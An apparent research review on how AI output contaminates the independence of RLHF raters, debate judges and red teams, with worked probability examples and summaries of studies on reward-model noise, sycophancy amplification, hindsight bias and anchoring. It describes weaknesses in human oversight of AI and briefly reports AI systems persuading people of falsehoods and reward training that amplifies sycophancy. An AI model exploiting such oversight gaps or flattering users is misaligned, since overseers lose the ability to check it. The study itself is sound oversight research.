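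Coyne recommends that companies separate the qualities they want raters to judge and choose a suitable role for each. An ordinary preference label mixes these qualities. For example, a rater comparing two answers about the Suez Canal may be judging both the tone and the date. If the company treats tone as a matter of its own taste, it doesn't need to care whether she learned that taste from a model, as long as she applies it correctly. For the date, it needs her independent knowledge, but the label doesn't show whether she chose the answer for its tone or its date.

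## What do contaminated labels do to agreement scores and reward models?

A company that checks a model's claim with a rater who has already read the claim can count some of the same evidence twice. A court can make the same mistake. Suppose DNA from a bite wound matches a suspect, and an expert who already knows this thinks the bite mark fits the suspect's teeth. The DNA match may have swayed her, and if it did, a court that treats the two findings as separate counts some of the DNA evidence twice.

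A simple case shows the size of the mistake. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the model and the rater each judge such claims correctly 80% of the time. Each is then four times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one (a likelihood ratio of 4). If they judge independently and both endorse the claim, the model's endorsement raises the odds that it is true from even to 4 to 1, and the rater's raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the rater only echoes the model, her endorsement adds no evidence, and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.

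A contaminated rater will usually be somewhere in between. Suppose she repeats the model's verdict 60% of the time and otherwise judges for herself, with 80% accuracy. Once the model has endorsed a claim, she will endorse it 92% of the time if it is true and 68% of the time if it is false. Her agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only about 1.35, which brings the probability to 84%. But her disagreement is as informative as an independent rater's, because she disagrees only when she has judged for herself. A company whose raters have seen the model's answers should therefore give their objections more weight than their approval.

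### How many independent raters is a group worth?

When raters share errors, statisticians can convert the group into an effective number of independent raters. If there are n raters and the average correlation between any two raters' errors is r, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five raters with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent raters. A hundred are equivalent to just under 2, and adding more never raises the total above 1/r. The same reduction applies to red-teamers who have read each other's findings. The formula measures the precision of a group's average, so it does not predict how often the majority will be right.

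Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that nobody seems to have measured r for RLHF raters. Even a small value could matter, because data suppliers often employ many people under the same conditions. In their illustration, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

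Researchers have measured r for AI models that act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while about 0.02% would be expected from nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

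For comparison, Kohli estimates that ten human annotators on three such tasks would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. The estimate is rough because Kohli drew ten labels per item from a pool of 100 without tracking who gave which. But it does show that people who work separately still tend to get the same difficult items wrong, so a positive r alone does not show contamination.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that letting each rater consult a different company's model may do little to keep the raters independent. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses with known preferences. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Among all the leading models they tested, those from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini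 models did.

Ignoring shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by giving five smaller models two kinds of prompt each, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs that all ten had judged. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of the sets when they treated all 1,000 votes as separate observations, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. A company that pools several human votes per item could make the same error.

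### Agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy

Companies often judge the quality of labels by how much raters agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions by coin flip. They agree on 50% of the questions, so kappa is 0. Now suppose both see the same suggested answers, also chosen by coin flip, and each rater independently adopts the suggestion 60% of the time. They both adopt it on 36% of the questions, where they always agree. On the other 64%, at least one of them is guessing, so they agree half the time. Their total agreement is 36% + 32% = 68%, and kappa rises to (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.36, even though both are still right only half the time.

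Kappa would also be 0.36 if the suggestions were right 90% of the time, which would raise each rater's accuracy to 74%, or only 10% of the time, which would lower it to 26%, so kappa can't be used to distinguish these cases. With random suggestions, 0.36 is also the correlation between the raters' errors, so the pair is equivalent to about 1.5 independent raters, even though the two raters look more reliable than before.

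The annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' study also agreed with each other more when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, and the suggestions inflated GPT-4's F1 scores. The problem predates chatbots. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied people who corrected the output of parsers, programs that label the grammar of a sentence. Researchers had long built answer keys this way to save time.

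Five MIT students labelled the grammar of 360 sentences written by learners of English. They had already completed two months of training and several more months of similar work. For each sentence, one student wrote labels from scratch and a second corrected them. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG. The researchers then scored both parsers against each of the three resulting sets of labels.

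| How students made the answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a person's labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected Turbo's labels | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected RBG's labels | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored about equally against the human key, but each outscored the other against the key that students had made from its own output. Scoring each parser against its own key also removed roughly a third of its apparent errors. Each parser also scored higher against the key made from the other's output than against the human key, probably because the two made some of the same mistakes.

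The higher scores did not come from better keys. Where the keys differed, the fifth student compared them without knowing which was which and preferred the human-based labels 57% to 64% of the time. That preference rose to 74% to 85% where a student had approved a label that only one parser had produced, and fell to 52% to 58% where both parsers had produced it, so agreement between the parsers was some evidence that a label was right. The students could see the parser's labels, so this was anchoring rather than a failure of memory, but a false memory of the parser's answer would distort a key in the same way.

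### When labels lean towards the model

A reward model learns from the labels, so it can learn an error that raters share. The Bradley-Terry model turns a score gap into a probability, and it can also be used to find the score gap that fits a set of labels. If a share p of labels favours response A over response B, that gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is positive when most labels favour A and negative when most favour B.

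Suppose response A says that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, and response B gives the right year, 1869. Among raters who have never seen the model's output, 40% prefer A, perhaps because it is better written. A's score minus B's is then ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, so the reward model scores B higher.

Now suppose the raters have been reading a model that keeps giving 1859, and that a share c of the labels simply repeats its verdict in favour of A. The remaining labels are the same mixture as before. The share of labels favouring A becomes

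(1 − c) × 0.4 + c.

If c = 0.3, 58% of the labels favour A. The score gap changes sign, to about +0.32, so the reward model now scores the wrong date higher.

Collecting more labels does not correct this. With 100 labels, the 95% confidence interval around 58% runs from about 48% to 68%, so the company might suspect that the result is due to chance. With 10,000 labels, it runs from about 57% to 59%, which looks conclusive.

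Contaminated labels overturn a majority most easily when raters are closely divided. Suppose the model's verdict is A. If 45% of unexposed raters prefer A, A wins once more than about 9% of labels repeat the model's verdict. The threshold is about 17% if 40% prefer A, and 37.5% if 20% do. Raters are presumably also more likely to adopt the model's verdict when they are unsure. If so, close comparisons would have the most contaminated labels and need the fewest to change the winner.

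The calculation assumes that the raters who repeat the model would otherwise have made the same choices as the other raters. If all of them would have picked A anyway, the share of labels favouring A would stay at 40%. The value of c is invented. It covers labels that repeat the model for any reason, including anchoring or asking a chatbot.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use nearly the same equation for a different concern, which is that stressful work changes what raters prefer. They distinguish a shared lean, which moves the average label even if each rater's choices are otherwise independent, from correlation between raters, which in their model makes the average less precise without moving it. Adding raters can improve precision, though less than one would hope, but it doesn't correct the shared lean.

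Training can also magnify a small lean in the labels. Developers usually train the main model to earn a high score from the reward model, while penalising it for moving too far from its starting point. If λ is the strength of that penalty, in the ideal case a shift of Δ in the gap between the scores for A and B multiplies the odds of the model giving A instead of B by e^(Δ/λ). If the share of labels favouring A rises from 50% to 53%, the gap shifts by only 0.12, but with a λ of 0.1 the odds of the model giving A more than triple.

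### Random errors do less damage

To test how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate, Wu took about 161,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of them, selected at random. Wu then trained reward models on the resulting data, using DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion).

Wu measured the reward margin, which is how much higher a model scores the response people chose than the one they rejected, averaged over test pairs. The margin fell by half when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Accuracy, the more usual measure, is the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scores higher. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30%.

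A small fall in accuracy can hide larger changes in a reward model's preferences. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa changed which response it preferred in 11% of the test pairs, but many of these changes cancelled out. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls this kind of accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because developers ultimately want a reward model that trains a good main model.

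These percentages exclude errors that the dataset already contained. Wu puts those at 10% to 15% of labels, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar tolerance of noise in another experiment. With a quarter of the labels random, a reward model scored 80% on a standard test, close to its score without added noise. Its score fell to chance only when all the labels were random.

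Accuracy holds up because random swaps shrink a majority but don't reverse it until half of the labels are wrong. The next table compares random swaps with labels that repeat the model's verdict, for a pair in which 40% of unexposed raters prefer A.

| Share of labels affected | Favour A after random swaps | Score gap | Favour A when labels repeat the model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | −0.41 |
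| 10% | 42% | −0.32 | 46% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 44% | −0.24 | 52% | +0.08 |
| 30% | 46% | −0.16 | 58% | +0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 70% | +0.85 |

In the 30% row, the raters who repeat the model change only 18% of the labels, because some of them would have picked A anyway. That is still enough to reverse the result, while swapping 30% of the labels at random is not. A company whose raters' errors lean towards its model therefore can't take Wu's thresholds of 16% and 33% as reassurance. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a reward model on preference pairs of which just 5% leaned towards a bias, and found that the bias grew when they used that reward model to select responses.

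Wu also chose which labels to swap by the size of the score gap. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps changed DeBERTa's preference in 40% of the test pairs, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps changed it in 23%. These results suggest that errors on close calls are especially harmful, although the swaps did not favour any model's judgements.

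Finally, Wu used the reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu did this for 200 prompts with up to 64 responses each, and graded the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. The improvement over a random pick shrank as Wu swapped more labels, and disappeared when half were swapped. Yet the corrupted reward models all gave their own picks higher scores as N grew, so a company that watched only those scores would think selection was working.

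Selection fails at 50%, as expected, because labels with half of the pairs swapped at random contain no information about what people prefer. The gradual decline before that point is more informative. But the reward model used for grading was trained on the same labels as the uncorrupted one used for selection, which probably makes the uncorrupted result look better than it should. Wu did not train a main model on any of the corrupted rewards.

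### Could the errors feed on themselves?

Each new version of the main model is trained using the reward model, and raters then read its outputs. Raters could therefore pick up an error from one version and favour it in their labels. The reward model would then learn to reward the error, and the next version would show it to raters more often.

Researchers have found evidence for several links in this loop. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) shows how reward models can pick up skews in preference data. Features such as unnecessary length correlated at 0.36 with the trained models' preferences, but at −0.12 with people's. These skews did not come from raters' exposure to a model, but a reward model cannot distinguish skews by their source.

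Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, even with unlimited data, raters' tendency to prefer agreeable answers can produce a reward that favours agreement, and that training on this reward then makes the main model more agreeable. They also tested public reward models on questions in which a user had stated a wrong belief. For 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score. Best-of-N selection increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as their theory predicts.

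One possible explanation, which Shapira and colleagues offer but did not test, is that raters share the user's mistake and reward answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the source of those beliefs would matter, because a rater who picked up 1859 from a model would reward a model both for repeating it and for agreeing with a user who believes it.

| Link | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
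|---|---|---|
| A model's output changes people's judgements | Shifts in diagnosing tissue, judging faces and labelling text | A study of working RLHF raters over time |
| Skewed labels change the reward model | Reward models that learn skews or lose their margin | Labels whose skew came from exposure |
| The reward model changes the main model's answers | Drift under best-of-N selection and some training experiments | Training on labels from exposed raters |
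| The new model changes raters further | Nothing directly | An experiment that goes round the loop several times with real raters |

Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces came closest to reproducing the whole feedback loop. The AI learned its bias from earlier participants and passed some of it on to new ones, but Glickman and Sharot did not then train another AI on the new participants' answers.

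*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes the full loop and compares it to the echo chambers that recommendation systems can create. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a mathematical version of the loop. It assumes that people's preferences drift towards each new model's output, so its result can't show that raters' preferences drift this way.

Whether an error lasts depends a lot on how the next model uses the labels. In the earlier example, 40% of unexposed raters prefer 1859 and 30% of labels repeat the model, so 58% of first-round labels favour 1859. If the next model gives 1859 exactly 58% of the time, and 30% of labels still repeat whichever answer the rater saw, the share favouring 1859 falls to about 45% in the second round and 42% in the third. It keeps falling towards 40%, so the error does not last.

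But if training makes the next model always give the higher-scoring answer, it will always say 1859, and 58% of labels will favour that answer in every round. Training for high rewards moves a model in this direction, though the penalty for changing too much limits the shift. The loop could also strengthen if raters come to trust the model more and c rises, or it could weaken if new raters replace those who have read the model's output. No experiment yet shows which is more likely.

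### What if the model is usually right?

The best argument for letting raters depend on a model is that their labels may become more accurate. Suppose raters working alone are right 70% of the time and the model is right 90% of the time. If raters repeat the model's verdict 60% of the time, their accuracy rises from 70% to 82%, which is an improvement for a company that only wants accurate training labels.

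The same change makes raters worse at catching the model's mistakes. If raters working alone are equally accurate whether or not the model is right, they catch 70% of its mistakes. When they repeat the model 60% of the time, they catch only 28%. The company's labels are still more accurate overall, so the overall accuracy figure doesn't reveal this decline.

Hossain and colleagues' results with AI judges illustrate that independence does not guarantee accuracy. On one dataset, the ten judges based on smaller models were equivalent to 3.75 independent judges, but their majority was right only 60% of the time. The three leading models were equivalent to 1.4, and their majority was right 93% of the time. On a second dataset, about safety, the leading models shared even more of their errors and were much less accurate. Their majority was right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller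 models, so most of their advantage disappeared.

The same trade-off appears with human raters. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on eight safety-related datasets. With AI assistance, raters corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. People and models often made different mistakes, so combining their judgements could in principle have beaten both. But on average, the combination methods tested added little over the better of the two alone.

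The form of the assistance may affect how much checking people still do. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes fact-checking experiments in which raters who saw the model's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. Showing them only the search results avoided this problem but didn't help them when the model was right, perhaps because they ignored the results.

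## Can a judge who has heard AI arguments give an independent verdict?

In a debate between AI systems, the arguments are meant to influence the judge. If she would have given the same verdict without them, there was no point in holding the debate. So her verdict can't be independent of those systems the way a reference answer should be independent of the model it is used to grade.

Researchers need to know what the judge believed before the debate, or they can't tell whether it helped. The judge also needs some knowledge that didn't come from the debaters to test what they say. If a company counts several judges' verdicts as separate opinions, no verdict should depend on another, or on a text that misled all the judges.

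### How accurate are human judges?

Most experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them student debaters, to argue about and judge questions on science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge had to choose between two answers using only their arguments and short quotations that the software had checked against the text.

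In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions but had AI systems argue. For each argument, the debater wrote 16 drafts and another model picked the most persuasive.

Because the stories were fiction, judges started with almost no opinion about the answers. Later studies used real-world facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific developments that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft.

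| Study | Who argued | Right before or without arguments | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Near chance | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Near chance | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 63% (debate), 61% (consultancy) | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 58% | 49% |

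Debate did better than consultancy in every row except the one with GPT-4, an early model that often repeated quotations and seldom answered its opponent's points. The last two comparisons are weaker evidence, because in Rahman and colleagues' study everyone judged consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 people who had engaged thoughtfully to judge the debates. Practice and selection could explain part of the difference.

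In Carro and colleagues' study, the people who read debates started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so part of their improvement may just reflect an unlucky start. The two groups had 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

### When the judge reports her starting belief too late

Suppose a judge thinks the United States probably did not ban supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Within an hour, she has read a debate on the question and come to believe, correctly, that it did. A form then asks what she thought before the debate, and she answers that she already thought there had probably been a ban.

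This is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overstate how well they would have predicted it. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in experiments he published from 1975 onwards. Participants read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. They rated an outcome as more likely when Fischhoff told them it had happened, whether or not it really had. They did so even when asked to answer as if they hadn't known.

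An experiment by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth is closer to the judge's situation. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of events such as Nixon meeting Mao. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

An error like this could hide much of a debate's effect. Among Carro and colleagues' 92 judges, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way, a net gain in accuracy of 16 percentage points. If the researchers had asked about starting beliefs only afterwards, and half of the judges who switched in each direction had remembered their final answer as their first, the gain would have appeared to be 8 points.

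Michael et al., Rahman et al. and Carro et al. all avoided this problem by asking judges what they believed before they saw the arguments. Khan et al. instead measured how often people chose the right answer without seeing any arguments. Their method can't show which individuals changed their minds, but it doesn't require judges to commit to an answer they may then feel they have to defend.

Whether debaters can see the judge's starting belief also matters. Michael and colleagues showed them the judge's probabilities, so they could aim their arguments at her doubts, while Carro and colleagues kept the probabilities hidden.

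### When an AI critique points out the error

Some companies give graders an AI-written critique along with the answer they are grading. Suppose the critique points out that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, not 1859. The mistake now looks obvious, and the grader may sincerely say she would have caught it herself. Nobody seems to have measured hindsight bias in this kind of grading, but Fischhoff's results give good reason to expect it.

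If a company believes such statements, it will overestimate how many errors its graders can find alone. Suppose a critic finds 60 real errors. Graders working alone would have found 24 of them, but after reading the critiques they say they would have found 42. The company would conclude that its graders can find 70% of these errors without help, when the true figure is 40%. It might then stop using the critic, or count 42 of the errors as found independently by both a person and a machine.

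Graders give a better record of their own judgment when they are asked to rate the work before they see the AI's opinion. *EduPanel* (2026) describes experts who rated teaching videos alone and then checked an AI system's assessments, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct assessments. They changed 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

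The experts missed more than half of the planted errors but usually kept their original ratings. Committing to a rating first may have protected them from the AI's mistakes. It may equally have made them reluctant to accept good corrections, since they changed their ratings about as rarely when the AI was right.

Giving people time to check doesn't guarantee that they will judge for themselves. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching the questions online, even when the answers were wrong. The paper also reanalyses earlier work in which people seemed to benefit from a simple way of working with a model, and suggests that they may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This gives good results while the model is usually right, but it leaves the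 model's answers unchecked on the questions where people most need a check.

A grader who reads a critique can recheck the work or simply accept what the critique says. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which reports experiments with AI judges, recommends finding out which of these a judge does before using the judge's verdicts as training rewards. One way to test human graders would be to include some false critiques, as *EduPanel* did with assessments, and see how many the graders accept.

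### When a debater's claim becomes background knowledge

A judge can also carry a claim from one debate into another. Suppose a debater wrongly says in passing that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, and the opponent, busy with a different point, doesn't correct it. A month later, the judge hears a debate about French finance in the 1860s. She rejects one side's argument, which depends on the canal still being under construction, because she thinks she knows that it was already open.

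A judge's existing knowledge is one of her main defences against false arguments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure of an answer, AI systems persuaded them of false claims as easily as true ones. When people were already confident of the truth, arguments for a falsehood were relatively less successful. But if some of a judge's confident beliefs came from an earlier debater, they could make her resist a true argument. Her confidence would be a poor guide to whether those beliefs were right, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

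One of Carro and colleagues' experiments suggests how a debate might affect later verdicts. They asked 89 people about one aspect of a topic, showed them a debate about it, and then asked about a different aspect. For example, someone who had read about US policy on supersonic flights might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. People were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% afterwards. Accuracy rose from 31% to 48% among those who had started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that no reliable supersonic aircraft had ever existed.

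Carro and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because a debate that corrects one belief may improve related ones. But a misleading debate could do equally wide damage, and someone who has judged one debate would no longer bring only her own knowledge to the next debate on the topic. The evidence is weak either way. The overall change could be due to chance, and people answered different questions before and after the debate. They also answered the later questions straight away, so they had little time to forget where they had learned something.

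The earlier experiments largely prevented this problem by using science fiction stories, because a false claim that a judge remembers about a character in one story will rarely affect her verdict on another. Companies that want judgements about medicine or law don't have that protection.

### When the judge meets the same material again

Even with fiction, a second question about the same story would be a problem. Suppose a judge reads a dozen quotations and decides whether a spaceship's captain is lying. The next week, she has to judge why the crew mutinied. She already knows much of the plot and has a view of the captain, so her starting belief partly comes from the first pair of debaters.

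Michael and colleagues therefore let each person judge only one question about each story. This rule was especially important because they showed judges the right answer after every debate to help them learn from their mistakes. A judge who returned to the same story would also have known which of the earlier debaters had been right.

Khan and colleagues also never reused a question or a story with their human judges, because "humans remember past experiments". This left only 200 usable questions for people, while the AI judges could see the same questions in every experiment. To limit learning, they gave the human judges no feedback after the initial training.

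Under either approach, a judge in her tenth week still differs from a judge in her first. Khan and colleagues' judges worked through seven batches of questions over five weeks before a final test that lasted another four. Even without feedback, they could get used to how the AI debaters argued. Michael and colleagues warn that questions a judge knows nothing about will be hard to find in other subjects, because she learns about the subject as she works.

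Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by having each person judge only one debate. Rahman and colleagues' judges took part in an average of 8.8 debates, after several consultancies. Each judge saw claims closely related to the same survey questions about the pandemic. A judge who had discussed cloth masks with a consultant might therefore have been repeating the consultant when she later gave her "starting" belief about another claim on masks.

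Average accuracy before the arguments was about the same in both phases, but this doesn't rule out carry-over. Half of the consultants argued for the wrong answer, so the harm they did could have cancelled out the help the others gave.

### When several judges read the same text

Using more judges doesn't help much if they all rely on the same flawed text. Suppose a debate runs to 40 pages, so a company has a model summarise it for three judges. The summary leaves out one side's best rebuttal, and all three vote for the other side. The judges never spoke to each other, but the same omission decided all three votes. Their verdicts are therefore correlated, and give the company less information than three independent verdicts would.

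Carro and colleagues tested voting by forming 72 groups of three people who had each read the same debate. The majority was right in 43% of the groups before reading it and 62.5% after. Individual judges in the three experiments that supplied the votes were right between 54% and 63% of the time after reading, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the debate, not the voting. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised the groups' accuracy after reading to 65%.

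These three judges voted without seeing each other's answers, but they all read the same debate, so a weak argument for the right answer could have misled all of them. Giving each judge a different debate on the same question could show how much of their agreement came from the shared text.

In another experiment, discussion among judges did not improve their accuracy on average. People read a debate, recorded a verdict, and then talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. Because the researchers recorded verdicts at both points, they could separate the effect of the debate from the effect of talking to other judges.

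### Does an opponent prevent these errors?

Debate has two advantages over a single model's answer. An opponent can challenge a false claim before the judge relies on it. The transcript also records who said what, so a company can trace a claim to a debater even if the judge believes she always knew it.

The evidence on immediate verdicts supports the first point. In Carro and colleagues' study, 4% of judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one after a debate, compared with 22.5% after a consultancy. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges with mainstream views made the same switch in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies, while the sceptics showed no clear difference between the two formats.

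But an opponent doesn't challenge everything. Michael and colleagues examined the debates between people that had ended in a wrong verdict. In 21% of them, the debater with the right answer had failed to respond to the other side, and in 25%, the judge had stopped the debate after one round, before anyone could reply. They also suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent can't refute it. That is reasonable if the opponent tried, but a debater limited to 150 words, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment, may ignore a false remark that doesn't affect the main question.

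A judge who rejects a claim after a successful challenge might still remember the claim a month later but forget the rebuttal. Taking an active part might add to this risk. In some of these experiments, the judge questioned the debaters or explained her verdict in writing, which can mean putting their claims into her own words. In the cryptomnesia experiments, people who had improved someone else's idea were more likely to mistake it for their own later. Questioning a claim differs from improving an idea, so the same effect may not occur in judges.

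The transcript helps only if someone checks it. A judge who is sure she learned a date at school has no reason to check. A company could search her past transcripts for the date, but it would first have to suspect that the date came from one of them.

### Testing what judges remember

No published debate experiment seems to have tested whether judges remember who said what. The experiments measure verdicts, confidence and sometimes reasons, usually within minutes of the last argument. A memory test would be fairly easy to add.

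Researchers could list the key claims in each debate and mix them with claims that nobody had made. After the verdict, the judge would say whether she believed each claim and where she had first come across it. She could choose the first debater, the second debater, a checked quotation, her own earlier knowledge, or nowhere before the test. A week later, she would answer the same questions without the transcript.

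The first test could strengthen the judge's memory of a claim, as a first test seems to have done in Marsh and colleagues' experiment with stories. Researchers should therefore hold back half of the claims until the second test.

They would also need a comparison group that answered the questions without reading the debate, because some judges will already have known some of the claims. Suppose 25% of judges say a week later that they already knew a debater's false claim, and 10% of the comparison group say the same. The 15-percentage-point difference would be an estimate of how often the debate created a false memory of prior knowledge.

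The same data could show whether an opponent's challenge to a false claim helps judges remember where they heard it, as well as decide the case. If judges said they had already known challenged and unchallenged falsehoods equally often, the challenge would have helped only with the verdict. Asking them to judge a related question at the end of the week would show whether the mistaken memories also changed their verdicts.

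## Can red teams that have seen earlier findings count as independent?

Developers bring in outside red teams partly because outsiders have less reason to overlook a model's flaws. But if a company gives the team a list of known flaws before testing, the testers start with the company's ideas about where to look. A new employee who hasn't read the earlier reports depends on the company for her salary, but she might think of a test that nobody there has tried.

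A tester's interests mostly affect whether she reports a flaw, while her ideas affect whether she finds it. As with raters, a team's finding is independent of an earlier report if the team would have made it anyway. A finding that isn't independent can still confirm that the flaw is real and unfixed. But developers may also use repeated findings to estimate how many flaws are left, and that works only if the teams found the flaws independently.

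### How examples shape new ideas

People trying to think of something new sometimes repeat a whole idea they have heard, as happened in the generate-new task. They may also borrow features of what they have seen for ideas that are otherwise their own. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, gave psychology students 20 minutes to draw as many new creatures for an imaginary planet, or as many new toys, as they could. Some students first looked at three examples for 90 seconds. The example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail, and the example toys all had a ball, used electronics and required a lot of physical activity.

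The researchers calculated how often each of the three features appeared in a student's designs, and averaged the results. In the first experiment, with 94 students, the average for creatures was 24% among those who had seen the examples and 11% among those who hadn't. For toys it was 35% and 22%. Both groups produced about three designs per person, so the examples didn't help students think of more.

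A short delay made little difference. In the second experiment, students who drew toys 23 minutes after seeing the examples averaged 32%, compared with 31% for those who started straight away. For creatures, the average fell from 42% to 26%, but it also fell from 19% to 10% among students who had seen no examples, so the delay may not have been the cause.

The students might have thought they were supposed to imitate the examples. To test this, Smith and colleagues divided 80 students into four groups for a third experiment, which used only creatures.

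| What students saw and were told | Antennae | Tail | Four legs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 20% | 16% | 13% | 16% |
| Examples, with the usual instructions | 21% | 34% | 20% | 25% |
| Examples, and told to be as different from them as possible | 23% | 53% | 22% | 33% |
| Examples, and told to produce similar ideas | 31% | 62% | 39% | 44% |

Students who were told to be different still used the examples' features about twice as often as students who had seen no examples (33% versus 16%). Students who saw the examples without that instruction used the features 25% of the time. The gap between 25% and 33% could be due to chance, so the instruction may not have increased copying. With only 20 students in each group, even the gap between 16% and 25% was not statistically significant, though the first two experiments had found a clear effect. Most of the difference came from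 tails, and antennae hardly changed.

Smith and colleagues concluded that the students were remembering the examples unintentionally. They didn't ask the students where the tails had come from, so the experiments show that the examples influenced the drawings, but not whether the students misattributed the source. Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1996) used the same drawing task and also found that the examples' features appeared much more often in drawings by people who had seen the examples.

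The influence can also be hard to spot by comparing the new ideas with the old ones. Marsh, Bink and Hicks showed people example creatures whose shared features all had to do with hostility. People then drew creatures with hostile features that none of the examples had. Similarly, a tester who reads a report about one type of flaw may look for more of that type without repeating any test from the report.

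Examples also influence engineers and designers. Smith and colleagues describe a 1991 study by Jansson and Smith in which engineering students and professional designers worked on products such as a spill-proof disposable cup and a measuring cup for blind people. Those who had seen an example design were more likely to use its features, including unsuitable ones and ones they had been told not to use. They also tended to leave out what the example left out, such as an overflow device on the measuring cup.

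Omissions are probably the greater danger for a red team. If all the flaws in a company's report involve conversations in English, a team that reads the report may test English more thoroughly and neglect other languages, even though nobody told the team to.

### When examples help

Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, distinguished restrictive examples, which keep people within the usual range of solutions, from expansive ones, which lead them beyond it. People who saw a restrictive example proposed less original solutions than people who saw expansive ones. If this applies to red teams, a briefing that describes one surprising flaw might do less harm than one that lists twenty variations on a familiar one.

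Seeing examples early and often can also improve the quality of people's work, as Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer (2012) found in *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work*. This is compatible with the results of Smith and colleagues, because a design can borrow from an example and still be good. A red team can likewise find a serious flaw by using an approach it read about.

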